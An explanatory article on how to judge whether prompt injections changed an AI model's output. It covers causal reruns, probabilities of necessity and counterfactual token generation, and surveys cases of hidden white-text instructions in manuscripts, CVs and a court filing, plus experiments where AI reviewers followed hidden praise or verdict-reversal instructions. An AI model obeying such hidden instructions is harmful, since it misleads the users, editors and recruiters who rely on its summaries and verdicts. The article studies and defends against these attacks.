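# Judging whether AI outputs produced under adversarial prompting can be relied on

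## What it means to rely on an output that hostile text may have shaped

People use assistants built on language models to summarise documents, answer questions, write code and, increasingly, send e-mails or make payments. Much of the text these assistants read, such as web pages, applicants' CVs and suppliers' reports, comes from strangers, some of whom write it to manipulate the model. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the output therefore has to judge both whether hostile text changed it and whether it is correct. These are separate judgements, because evidence that answers one question often has no bearing on the other.

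### Instructions and data in one stream

An assistant's developer writes standing instructions for it, called the system prompt. Software joins these to the user's request and any documents the request calls for, and the model receives the whole as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, the weakness arises because models "combine the data and instruction channels", which lets whoever controls the data affect what the system does.

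Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by sending commands and visitors' input separately, so that the database engine never treats the input as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), warns against expecting the same fix for language models. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and has no built-in boundary between data and instructions. Developers can label the untrusted text, or train a model to give their own instructions priority. This makes attacks harder, but the labels are tokens in the same sequence. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other companies, persistent attackers have consistently found ways around such labels.

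### The main terms

Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to disregard the shop's rules and grant a refund. An indirect injection arrives in a document, web page or tool result that the model processes for someone else. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve the candidate for interview. People have planted such lines in real CVs, scientific papers and court filings. The victim of an indirect injection is often the user, who may never have seen the injected text.

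A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a user might ask the model to play a character who has no rules, then ask the character how to make a poison.

An agent is a model that works in steps and acts through tools such as e-mail, a browser or a payment service. Software passes each of the model's requests, known as tool calls, to the tool and returns the result to the model as further input. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks that stay close to the user's task, uses a banking agent as one example. The user wants a recurring payment to a certain account for the amount he usually pays for Spotify. The agent looks up recent transactions and makes a tool call that schedules a payment of 50.0. An attacker who can write the subject line of an incoming transfer puts an instruction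 there to schedule 51.0 instead.

A run is one execution of the system, from its input to its final output. For a summary, a run may be a single answer, but for the banking agent it includes every look-up and tool call up to the closing message. A change early in the agent's run can alter what it reads later.

### Why identical inputs give different outputs

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the step. Later probabilities depend on the tokens already drawn, so a different word in the first sentence of a summary can lead to a different third paragraph.

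A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a study of AI-written code, gives the textbook account, in which a higher temperature flattens the distribution and makes unlikely tokens more probable, while at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token and so produces the same output every time. In practice, models that companies host on their servers often produce varying outputs even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this variation to rounding and batching. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can affect the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests from several users in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The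 batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which a user cannot see or control.

The resulting differences can be large. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, gave the model Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 customer comments and asked for the main themes, ten times for each of three questions. They then matched the themes of every pair of runs by meaning, so that a mere change of wording would not count. If two runs list K₁ and K₂ themes and M of them match, their measure of churn is

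1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂),

which is 0 when all themes match and 1 when none do. The average was 0.765. For two lists of five themes, that corresponds to little more than one theme in common. The comments were identical each time, so no hostile text could account for the differences. When the same model worked from a stored set of categories, churn fell to 0.104, so the way a developer builds the system matters a good deal too.

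If someone investigating a suspected attack removes the suspect text and the output changes, chance alone may explain the change. Whether the text caused the original output therefore depends on how likely that output was with the text (p1) and how likely it would have been without it (p0).

### One summary, four possibilities

A purchasing manager asks an assistant to summarise what matters to a buyer in a valve supplier's annual report. In the report, the supplier discloses that it recalled a batch of valves in March. Someone has also added an instruction to the file, in white text on a white page, that summaries of the document must not mention the recall. The manager does not see the instruction, but the software extracts it with the rest of the text. This hidden instruction is the suspect input, the part of what the system read that may have been written to manipulate it. The clean version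 is the same file with the instruction removed or replaced by neutral text.

Suppose the summary leaves out the recall, but the assistant would have mentioned it if given the clean version. Then the hidden line changed the result, and the result is wrong. People who worry about prompt injection usually have this case in mind.

The summary may equally well be unaffected by the line and mention the recall. In that case it is correct, and the manager can use it even though the file contained an attack.

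It is also possible that the supplier disclosed the recall in a footnote on page 88, and that the assistant overlooks such footnotes in nearly every run, with or without the hidden line. The summary is again wrong because it omits the recall, as the attacker wanted, but the hidden line did not cause the omission. This summary could be identical to the one that the hidden line did corrupt, and the manager could not tell them apart by reading them.

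Lastly, the assistant may report the recall and warn that the file contains hidden text addressed to AI systems. This text changed the output, because without it there would have been no warning, but the output is correct and the warning makes it more useful.

Gong and colleagues build both distinctions into their tests. They count an attack as successful only if the deviation it asks for appears under attack and is absent from an attack-free run on the same task, which is meant to exclude cases like the overlooked footnote. They also check whether the deviation is an error at all, because a changed answer may be a paraphrase or another acceptable answer. This check is hard to automate. When three experts reviewed 150 supposedly incorrect answers that had passed the automatic check on language tasks, their majority verdict confirmed 91.3 per cent as errors. Comparing against a single attack-free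 run can also mislead, because outputs vary between runs. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but Claude Opus 5 does not accept the setting and Kimi K3 requires a temperature of one.

A summary can look entirely on topic and still contain what an attacker asked for. On one set of summarising tasks in the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol followed at least one of three instructions unrelated to the user's request, such as adding praise for a brand of hardware, on 1.0 per cent of the tasks. When the instructions instead asked for a summary with an error, such as one that listed only the severe symptom of a disease, the figure was 46.5 per cent.

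### What counts as right

An output is right if it does what the user asked and obeys the rules the system was supposed to follow, regardless of the attacker's text. Gong and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a workshop announcement from planning notes. If an injected instruction moves the start from 10 a.m. to 11 a.m., the announcement is false. If the instruction instead adds the organiser's private phone number, every statement may be true, but the announcement still breaks the user's instruction to leave out private details. The valve summary that omits the recall also fails, though it may contain no false sentence.

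A summary can also accurately summarize a false report. If the supplier recalled two batches but admitted to only one, an accurate summary will repeat the understatement. The manager has to decide whether she is relying on the summary to learn what the supplier wrote or what happened to the valves.

With jailbreaks, too, knowing why a model gave an answer does not establish whether the answer is correct. If a model reliably refuses a plain request but answers the same request in disguise, the disguise caused it to answer. The answer may still be wrong, and a user who got it by trickery has no special reason to believe it.

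The manager should care whether the hidden line changed the summary because she will not check every statement and omission against the report. She asked for a summary to avoid reading the report, so she will check a few points at most. Ordinary errors may turn up in such a sample, but an attacker chooses where to put an error and will prefer a place where she is unlikely to look. An omission leaves no sentence to check. She should therefore trust the unchecked parts less if she learns that the hidden line changed the summary. If it did not, the assistant's usual reliability still applies, which may or may not be good enough for buying valves.

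### Finding hostile text

Finding a hidden instruction in a model's input does not show that the output changed or that it is wrong, though caution may justify discarding the output. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, call the presence of an injection and the success of an attack "distinct events". They ran 2,000 attacks against each of two models, placing instructions in external content that the model had to process. In their printed examples, the task is to summarise a support conversation or a support ticket. An attack counted as successful only if the response materially did what the planted instruction demanded. 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 569 on Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, so the models did not carry out the planted instruction in 60 and 72 per cent of cases respectively.

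The researchers had replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that worked, so these rates are not what to expect in daily use. A failed attack can also change the output. Gupta and Tembey count a response that refuses or warns about the planted instruction as a failure for the attacker, but the user may get a warning she would not otherwise have seen, or no summary. Their labels cover only compliance with the attacker, so a response that resisted the instruction could still be a bad summary.

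Searching a file for an injection and finding none is also weak evidence that the output is reliable. NIST lists several ways to conceal an injection: in parts of a file that people do not see, in an encoding that the model can decode, or on a second page that the first tells the model to visit. Even a file without an injection can yield a wrong summary.

### Kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Did the suspect input change the result? | Is the result right? |
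|---|---|---|
| Running the system again, with the suspect input and with the clean version | Direct evidence, given enough runs | None. A system can repeat the same wrong answer, as Bagal and colleagues point out |
| Guarantees by design, which limit what untrusted text can affect | Excludes some changes in advance, for the actions and information flows that the design covers | Little. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves false statements by the model outside its scope |
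| Attack tests | Shows how often the tested attacks worked on a system, not what happened in a particular run | Little, unless the test also scores correctness |
| Detectors | Indicates that hostile text is present, and with some methods that the model may be following it | None |
| Checks of the content against sources | Little, since an error can have other causes | Direct evidence, for the points checked |

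## What counts as a change, and how to estimate it

Suppose the purchasing manager then asks the assistant whether the valve supplier belongs on her shortlist, and the assistant recommends it. The white text in the file turns out to contain a second instruction, to give the supplier a favourable verdict. She wants to know whether that instruction produced the recommendation. She cannot find out by deleting the instruction and asking once more, because the same file can lead to different answers on different runs.

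Let p1 be the probability that a run on the file as she received it ends in a favourable verdict, and p0 the same probability for the clean version. The difference p1 − p0 is the average effect of the suspect input. Anyone with access to the assistant can estimate both probabilities by running it many times on each version and counting the favourable verdicts. Suppose a colleague runs it 20 times on each version and gets a favourable verdict in 18 runs with the hidden instruction and in 6 without it. The estimates are p1 = 0.9 and p0 = 0.3, so the estimated average effect is 0.6.

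The colleague should count only fresh runs. The original run was questioned because its verdict was favourable, so including it would push the estimate of p1 upwards. The fresh runs also need the same model, settings and request as the original, which is a problem if the provider has since changed the model.

### Choosing the clean version

The value of p0 depends on how the colleague removes the hidden instruction. If he deletes the whole annual report, the assistant has to judge the supplier from little more than its name. Favourable verdicts may then become rarer because the sales figures are gone, whatever effect the instruction had. That comparison measures the effect of the whole report. Cutting only the instruction keeps the supplier's real content and comes closer to the manager's question, although it shortens the input slightly. Replacing the instruction with a neutral sentence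 of equal length keeps the length constant, but the new words may have an effect of their own.

Even trivial edits can change what a model produces. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, continue news headlines, and used a classifier to label the political leaning of each continuation. One headline, about a challenge to Donald Trump to debate, led OLMo to write right-leaning text in 8 of 10 runs. When the researchers masked the word "to" with underscores, the count fell to 1 in 10. In another test, a prompt about the website Breitbart led Llama to produce toxic text in 9 of 100 runs, but in none after they masked the word "Under". Larger assistants may be less sensitive to such edits. Still, an investigator who cuts a suspect sentence and sees the output change should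 also try cutting a harmless sentence of similar length. If that has the same effect, the investigator can conclude little about the hidden instruction from the change.

Goethals and colleagues mostly mask words rather than delete them, because underscores show the model that some text was there. They hold that the right replacement depends on what the explanation is for. For a suspected attack, a sensible aim is to restore what the model would have read if nobody had tampered with the file. That means cutting any line the attacker added and, if he rewrote the supplier's sentence about the recall, putting the original back if someone still has a copy.

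### Deciding when two outputs count as the same

Recommendations longer than a few words almost never match word for word, even when they come from the same file. If the colleague compared wording, he would find a change in nearly every run of both versions and learn nothing about the instruction. Comparing meaning allows for paraphrase, but a person or another model must judge each pair, and either can make mistakes. Decisions and actions are easier to compare. A verdict is either favourable or not, and a banking agent that schedules a payment of 51.0 instead of 50.0 has acted differently even if its closing message is the same.

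However, comparing only verdicts can miss damage. The assistant might recommend the supplier equally often in both sets of runs, but leave out the recall only when it reads the hidden text. The manager would then need a separate p1 and p0 for the omission.

Goethals and colleagues score each output with a classifier and summarise the scores over all the runs. The result depends on the summary they choose. In one example, they gave GPT-2, an old and small model, the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. The stories were often very negative in tone, but some were positive. Without the word "horrible", the average tone rose above neutral, though a good number of stories were still negative. So "horrible" explains why the average was negative. A user who wanted negative stories to be very rare would get a different explanation, or none. The approach also requires an adequate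 classifier, which the researchers assume exists.

Whoever runs the comparison should choose the criterion for a change before reading the outputs. Among 40 answers, some feature, such as being long or mentioning price, will nearly always be more common in one set than in the other by chance.

### How many runs

A 95% interval expresses how far an estimate may be off because of the limited number of runs. The method that produces it captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated experiments. By Wilson's method, a standard one for small counts, 18 favourable verdicts in 20 runs give an interval for p1 from 0.70 to 0.97, and 6 in 20 give one for p0 from 0.15 to 0.52. Newcombe's method combines them into an interval for the difference:

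lower end: 0.6 − √((0.90 − 0.70)² + (0.52 − 0.30)²) = 0.30

upper end: 0.6 + √((0.97 − 0.90)² + (0.30 − 0.15)²) = 0.77

The hidden instruction therefore made a favourable verdict more likely, but the size of the effect remains quite uncertain.

With 5 runs of each version, the colleague might have seen the same difference as 4 favourable verdicts against 1. The interval would then have run from zero to 0.83, so he could not have ruled out that the instruction had no effect. If every run had an even chance of a favourable verdict, with or without the instruction, two sets of 5 would still differ by 3 or more in about 11 per cent of such experiments, while two sets of 20 would differ by 12 or more in about 0.02 per cent. With so few runs, he could also miss a real effect. If the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, 5 runs of each version will show a lead of at most one favourable verdict about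 11 per cent of the time.

| Runs of each version | Favourable with the hidden instruction | Favourable with the clean version | 95% interval for p1 − p0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.00 to 0.83 |
| 20 | 18 | 6 | 0.30 to 0.77 |
| 80 | 72 | 24 | 0.46 to 0.70 |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 600 | 0.58 to 0.62 |

Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many runs. Rare outcomes also need more runs. If a hidden instruction causes a wrong payment in 2 per cent of runs, two out of three experiments with 20 runs each will show none. For this reason, Goethals and colleagues used 10 runs per prompt for political leaning and tone but 100 for toxic language, which most of their prompts seldom or never produced. Alternating between the two versions also helps, because any change in the provider's service during the test then affects both equally.

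### Searching for an edit that removes a trait

The manager knows which text to suspect, but when nobody does, Goethals and colleagues' algorithm can search for the smallest edit to a prompt that removes a given trait from the output. They call such an edit a prompt-counterfactual explanation. The algorithm first runs the original prompt several times and computes a score, such as the share of right-leaning continuations. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the algorithm masks each word in turn, runs the prompt again and records the new score. If masking a word brings the score below the threshold, that word is an explanation. The algorithm then tries combinations of the remaining words, smallest first, until it has found five explanations or 60 seconds have passed. For long prompts it can mask sentences instead of words. An explanation counts as minimal if no part of it would be enough.

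Most outputs had several explanations. For right-leaning continuations, the algorithm found an average of 3.06 explanations per headline for Llama and 4.77 for OLMo, nearly all of them single words. OLMo's average is close to the limit of five, so a longer search would probably have found more. For stories with a negative tone, the algorithm typically had to mask about two sentences together. So even if cutting the hidden instruction removes the favourable verdict, cutting something else might remove it too.

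The researchers also checked whether the words they had found affected other prompts. They took the 20 words that appeared in explanations most often relative to their use, and selected 100 new headlines in which these words were frequent. OLMo continued these headlines with right-leaning text 49.8 per cent of the time, compared with 38.3 per cent for 100 headlines chosen at random. Replacing the 20 words with synonyms lowered the figure to 31.4 per cent. Both differences were statistically significant, so the words also affected headlines other than those in which the algorithm had found them.

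Their other two tests are less convincing. New prompts built from words in the explanations for toxic language produced toxic text 3.0 per cent of the time, compared with 2.3 per cent for prompts built from random words of the most toxic prompts. Chance could easily produce that gap, because there were about 100 prompts of each kind and results varied widely between prompts. In the story test, paraphrasing the sentences that the algorithm had identified lowered the average negativity score from 0.39 to 0.28, but paraphrasing random sentences lowered it to 0.31. Most of the improvement therefore came from paraphrasing itself, which is another reason for an investigator to compare a suspect edit with an innocent one.

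Ten runs per word are few for a search that tests many words. If masking a word leaves the true rate of right-leaning text at 60 per cent, there is still a 17 per cent chance that fewer than five of the ten continuations will be right-leaning and the algorithm will wrongly report the word as an explanation. At that rate, a ten-word headline would yield one or two false explanations on average. An investigator should therefore retest, with fresh runs, any word or sentence that the search reports. Masking every sentence of a whole annual report in turn also takes many runs, so finding which part of a long input mattered requires methods that need fewer.

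### From the average to one particular run

The manager is asking about the one recommendation she received. An average effect of 0.6 does not tell her whether that run would have ended differently without the hidden instruction. The quantity she needs is the probability of necessity. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define it as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred in the absence of a suspected cause, given that both the cause and the outcome did occur. They show that p1 and p0 confine it to a range:

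max(0, (p1 − p0) / p1) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − p0) / p1)

With p1 = 0.9 and p0 = 0.3, the lower limit is 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67 and the upper limit is 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.78, so the instruction was probably necessary for the favourable verdict.

Suppose that 90 of 100 runs on the file with the hidden instruction end in a favourable verdict, and that only 30 of the same runs would have done so if the assistant had been given the clean version, with everything else unchanged. If all 30 are among the original 90, the other 60 depended on the instruction, which gives the lower limit of 60/90 = 0.67. If instead the 10 runs that ended unfavourably with the instruction would have ended favourably without it, only 20 of the 30 are among the original 90. The other 70 then depended on the instruction, which gives the upper limit of 70/90 = 0.78.

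More runs would not narrow this range. They would make the estimated rates of 90 and 30 in 100 more precise, but each real run uses only one version of the file. Nobody sees how the same run would have ended with the other version, so nobody can count how many of the 30 are among the 90. The limits would still be 0.67 and 0.78 after 2,000 runs of each version at the same rates. Tian and Pearl prove that these limits are the best possible without further assumptions.

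One such assumption, which statisticians call monotonicity, is that the instruction never turns a favourable verdict into an unfavourable one. Under it, the probability of necessity equals the lower limit, 0.67. The medical equivalent, that a harmful exposure never protects anyone, is often plausible. Monotonicity is less plausible here, because an assistant that detects a hidden instruction may warn the user or mark the supplier down. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops a way to tighten the limits using other partial knowledge of how a system works.

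The width of the range depends on the outcome the manager asks about. When p1 is larger than p0, the distance between the limits is the smaller of p0 and 1 − p1, divided by p1. This distance is zero if the clean version never produces the outcome. For example, if the recommendation cites an award that only the hidden text mentions, p0 is close to zero and the hidden text was almost certainly necessary for that citation. Twenty clean runs without the award do not quite prove this, since p0 could still be as high as about 0.14. If p1 and p0 are both 0.5, the average effect is zero but the limits are 0 and 1. The instruction may have had no effect on any run, or it may have reversed every verdict, half of them in each direction.

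The limits also have sampling error, because the colleague has only estimates of p1 and p0. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often held a defendant responsible if exposure more than doubled the risk (p1/p0 > 2). The lower limit equals 1 − 1/(p1/p0), so a ratio above 2 means that the exposure was more likely than not necessary for the harm. In the example the ratio is 3. But with 20 runs of each version, its 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 6, and a ratio of 1.5 would put the lower limit at only 0.33. At the same rates, the colleague would need roughly 60 runs of each version to raise the lower end of the interval to 2.

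These limits also assume that cases with the suspected cause don't differ systematically in any other way from cases without it. Reruns of a single file meet this assumption because the tester decides which version the assistant reads. A comparison of suppliers who hide instructions with suppliers who don't may violate it, since weak suppliers may be more likely to hide them. Tian and Pearl show the danger with invented figures for a drug. In a controlled trial, 16 of 1,000 patients who took the drug died, against 14 of 1,000 who did not, which by itself would suggest a probability of necessity of 0.125. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. Together, the two sets of figures imply that every user who died would have survived without the drug, because the patients who were going to die anyway had avoided it.

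### Reusing the same random draws

Some researchers try to answer the question about the single run directly. They keep the random draws that produced the original output and use them again with an edited input. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this with a procedure called Gumbel-max sampling. At each step, the software draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary from a bell-like but lopsided distribution, the Gumbel distribution. It adds each number to the logarithm of that token's probability and picks the token with the highest total:

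next token = the token t with the largest value of log(probability of t) + (random number for t)

Over many draws, this method selects each token as often as its probability requires. It also separates the model's probabilities from chance. To find out what the assistant would have written without the hidden instruction, the software computes the probabilities from the clean version and adds the recorded random numbers, token by token, which produces one definite text.

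Chatzi and colleagues record the state of the random number generator at each step of the original output, which takes very little memory. Setting the same random seed is not enough, because inputs of different lengths can put the random numbers out of step with the tokens. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) covers texts whose random numbers nobody recorded. Given the text and access to the model's probabilities, its algorithm samples random numbers that could have produced the text. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the idea to student writing. Its method changes the target score in the prompt and reuses the random numbers to obtain a version of a text that earns a different score but otherwise stays similar.

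Even when the draws are reused, changing a model can alter unrelated parts of its output. Ravfogel and colleagues altered GPT2-XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, then regenerated 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris. Of the new sentences, 54.6 per cent mentioned Rome and 45.4 per cent still mentioned Paris. Unrelated details changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founder became a pope and its founding date moved back by 200 years.

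The method favours the original output. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, tokens A and B have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the software picks A. If an edit to the input changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the software will certainly pick A again with the same random numbers, although a fresh run would pick B 30 per cent of the time. In general, another token can replace the chosen one only if its probability has risen relative to that of the chosen token. The researchers regard this stability as desirable because it keeps the two texts consistent. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) treats it as a limitation for agents, because favouring the same tokens does not ensure a consistent meaning.

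The bigger difficulty is that other procedures produce the same probabilities but give different answers about the single run. For example, two programs could each decide the verdict on the supplier by drawing a number u uniformly between 0 and 1. With the hidden instruction, both give a favourable verdict if u is below 0.9. With the clean version, program A does so if u is below 0.3, and program B if u is 0.7 or more. Both therefore match the observed rates of 90 and 30 per cent. If a run with the hidden instruction ended favourably, u must have been below 0.9. Under program A, the clean version would have reversed that verdict if u was at least 0.3, which has a probability of 0.67. Under program B, it would have done so if u was below 0.7, which has a probability of 0.78.

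These are the two limits of the probability of necessity. No number of runs can show which program is at work, because every run has the same probabilities under both. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019), which introduced Gumbel-max sampling for questions of this kind, makes the same point with an example of four possible outcomes. The paper says that the assumptions behind such answers "cannot be tested by data", and it assumes stability because this avoids counterintuitive results. With only two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, so if the verdict on the supplier were a single token, Gumbel-max sampling would always give a probability of necessity of 0.67, the lower limit.

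Someone who can inspect the provider's software may be able to tell which procedure it uses. But the provider could switch procedures without changing the probability of any output, and the switch would change the answer about the manager's recommendation. It would be odd for such a switch to determine whether we blame the hidden instruction.

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues for dropping the shared draws. On his account, the original run gives no information about how the draws would have fallen with a different prompt, so a fresh run on the edited prompt already shows what might have happened. The probability that the clean version would have led to an unfavourable verdict is then 1 − p0, or 0.70 in the example, which lies between the two limits. This approach works with any model one can query, whereas reusing the draws requires access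 to the sampling software, which the most popular commercial services do not offer. Beckers accepts that a preference for outputs close to the original is useful for some purposes, but he considers it a handicap for explaining an output, because an explanation depends on finding edits that change the result. In an investigation of a hidden instruction, the same preference would make the instruction look less influential. His own answer also assumes that the draws in the imagined run are independent of those in the real one, and reruns cannot test that either.

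With an agent, some of the randomness comes from outside the model. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, studied an agent that configures a simulated mobile phone network, and asked how the network would have performed if the operator had worded the request differently. They could reuse the agent's random draws, but had to infer the network's from its recorded behaviour and a simplified simulator. Over 100 test cases, their estimates of data throughput had an average error of 0.15, compared with 0.28 for running the agent and the network afresh. For delays, the errors were 0.35 and 0.52. However, they defined the correct answer as the network's behaviour under the new request with the same random seed, so a fresh run, which uses a different seed, was bound to do worse. The experiment shows that their method can recover much of the network's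 hidden randomness, but not that holding this randomness fixed is the right way to define what would have happened.

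## Hidden instructions in papers, CVs and court filings

In most known cases of hidden instructions, someone found the text in a file, but nobody knows what any model did with it. The text can show that an author tried to manipulate a model, and experiments can show how often such attempts succeed. Editors and recruiters seldom have the evidence needed to tell whether an attempt changed a particular review or hiring decision.

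### Instructions in papers and a court filing

In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in manuscripts on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before peer review. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched the site for typical phrases and counted 18 such papers. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance and two to do both. The remaining three listed strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to admit. A search for known phrases misses instructions worded differently, so 18 is a minimum.

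According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Waseda University defended the practice as a response to reviewers who use AI. Lin rejects this defence because the instructions consistently asked for favourable treatment, whereas a genuine trap would ask for something of no use to the author, such as a review of a different paper.

Lin found no hidden instructions in published papers at the time. In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* described one in a biomechanics journal. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, has retracted the paper for a breach of editorial policy, and the retraction notice, quoted in Times Higher Education, includes no claim that the text affected a review. The authors confirmed that they added the instruction to the revised manuscript, so it cannot have influenced reviews of the first version. Retraction Watch also describes a preprint with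 an instruction hidden in a figure, in tiny type the same colour as the graph. The journal version does not contain the instruction, and a reader cannot tell which version the reviewers received.

A Connecticut court case is unusual because the effect of the hidden text is known. In July 2026, a plaintiff representing himself in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group* filed a motion containing tiny white text that told any AI model reading it to agree with him. Someone at the court noticed odd white space on the page. Judge Walter Spader stated that the court does not use AI to process documents, so the text had no effect on its decisions, 404 Media reports. He still punished the plaintiff, who had called the text an audit of the court and must now file on paper. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, Spader reasoned that a concealed message to the court is improper because the other side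 cannot see or answer it.

404 Media also uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against the plaintiff and, when asked, claimed to have noticed the instruction and ignored it. 404 Media ran this test only once and didn't compare it with a version of the motion without the instruction, so the result shows that the instruction can fail, but not how often or whether it made the ruling less harsh.

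Organisations that punish hidden instructions generally do so whether or not the instructions worked. The rules of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, classify hidden instructions as research misconduct, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), and Lin likewise considers the intention decisive. Ignoring the effect is reasonable when deciding whether to punish someone, but an editor deciding whether to keep a review still needs to know whether the hidden text changed it.

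### Hidden text in CVs

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Their program first looked for text people would not see, such as text smaller than 4 points or almost the same colour as the background. A language model then judged whether each passage was an attempt to manipulate the screening or a formatting accident. The program flagged 2,030 CVs, about 1 per cent.

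The researchers call this figure a lower bound because the program may have missed some cases, but it also raises false alarms. They checked samples by hand and estimated that 86.1 per cent of its alarms were genuine, which would make about 280 of the 2,030 false. To look for missed cases, they inspected 100 CVs that both this program and a second detector had passed, and found no hidden text. With a sample of that size, up to 3 per cent of such CVs could still contain hidden text, three times the share that the program found.

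In more than 90 per cent of the flagged CVs, the hidden text consisted of lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement, with no command. Some of these CVs date from 2019, when few employers screened applicants with language models, and the researchers think these applicants wanted to deceive keyword searches. In the longer of two datasets, 0.6 to 0.8 per cent of CVs contained hidden text between 2019 and 2023. The share rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024 and fell back to 0.67 per cent in the second half of 2025.

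A hidden list of skills works differently from a hidden command. If a model reads an invisible claim to ten years of programming experience and rates the applicant higher, it has done what the recruiter asked, using information that may be false. The same claim in visible text would have affected the model in the same way, but a human reader could have questioned it. If the claim is true, the hidden text may have made the rating more accurate. A test that measures only whether a model obeys planted commands would miss most of what Zhang and colleagues found.

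The researchers did not measure whether the hidden text helped anyone, because the CVs came without records of who was interviewed or hired and they chose not to test attacks on live systems. *ResumeShield* (2026) summarises controlled experiments in which hidden self-promotion improved an applicant's ranking when the applicants were similarly qualified and few of them used it, but the advantage collapsed once many did. The effect of one applicant's hidden text therefore depends on the other applicants' CVs. Checking whether it changed a ranking requires rerunning the ranking for the whole pool and deciding whether to remove hidden text from only the suspect CV or from all of them.

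### How AI reviewers respond on average

*Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (Choi, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2026) compared AI reviews of a paper with and without hidden text. The study used four versions of one urology paper. One had no flaws, and the other three had flaws planted in the methods, the results or the discussion. Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini reviewed the versions, 30 times in each condition. In half of the conditions, the file contained a sentence in white type that praised the article and recommended acceptance without revision.

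When the researchers asked for an ordinary review, the models never recommended accepting a file without the hidden sentence, but nearly always recommended accepting one with it. On a scale of 1 to 5, Gemini's average score rose from 2.50 to 5.00, GPT-4o mini's from 3.14 to 4.85 and Haiku's from 4.00 to 4.99. If 30 runs on one version without the hidden sentence produce no acceptance, the probability of acceptance without it is probably below 0.10. In that case, at least nine in ten acceptances of that version with the sentence would not have happened without it.

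The rise from zero to nearly 100 per cent partly reflects the choice of outcome measure. Haiku gave every clean file 4 points out of 5 but did not recommend acceptance, so the hidden sentence turned a good review into an enthusiastic one. Gemini's reviews went from mediocre to perfect.

Asking for a strict review did not solve the problem. Haiku and Gemini still recommended acceptance whenever the hidden sentence was present. GPT-4o mini almost never did, but it asked for only minor revisions and gave higher scores than it gave clean files. The models also listed all the planted flaws in only 8.5 per cent of reviews with the sentence, compared with 18.9 per cent of reviews of clean files. In a preprint of the study, *Invisible Text Injection*, the researchers also told the models outright to reject the paper. The sentence then had no significant effect on the scores, but the models still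 found fewer flaws, so an editor who compared only the scores would have missed the effect of the attack.

In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) had four models each review 180 papers on cardiology and critical care, half preprints and half published. They then hid in each file an instruction to reach the opposite verdict and asked for a new review. Across all models, the verdict changed in 608 of 720 cases, or 84.4 per cent.

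| Model | Accepted at first | Of these, rejected after a hidden instruction to reject | Rejected at first | Of these, accepted after a hidden instruction to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 153 | 124 (81%) | 27 | 25 (93%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 165 | 161 (98%) | 15 | 15 (100%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 177 | 177 (100%) | 3 | 3 (100%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 148 | 88 (59%) | 32 | 15 (47%) |

Each model reviewed each clean file only once, so some verdicts might have changed on a second reading even without hidden text. We can estimate the range for Opus 4, which accepted 82 per cent of the clean files. At one extreme, its verdict on each paper is fixed, and a second clean review would change nothing. At the other, it accepts every paper with a probability of 0.82, whatever the quality, and a second clean review would reject about 18 per cent of the papers it first accepted and accept about 82 per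 cent of those it first rejected.

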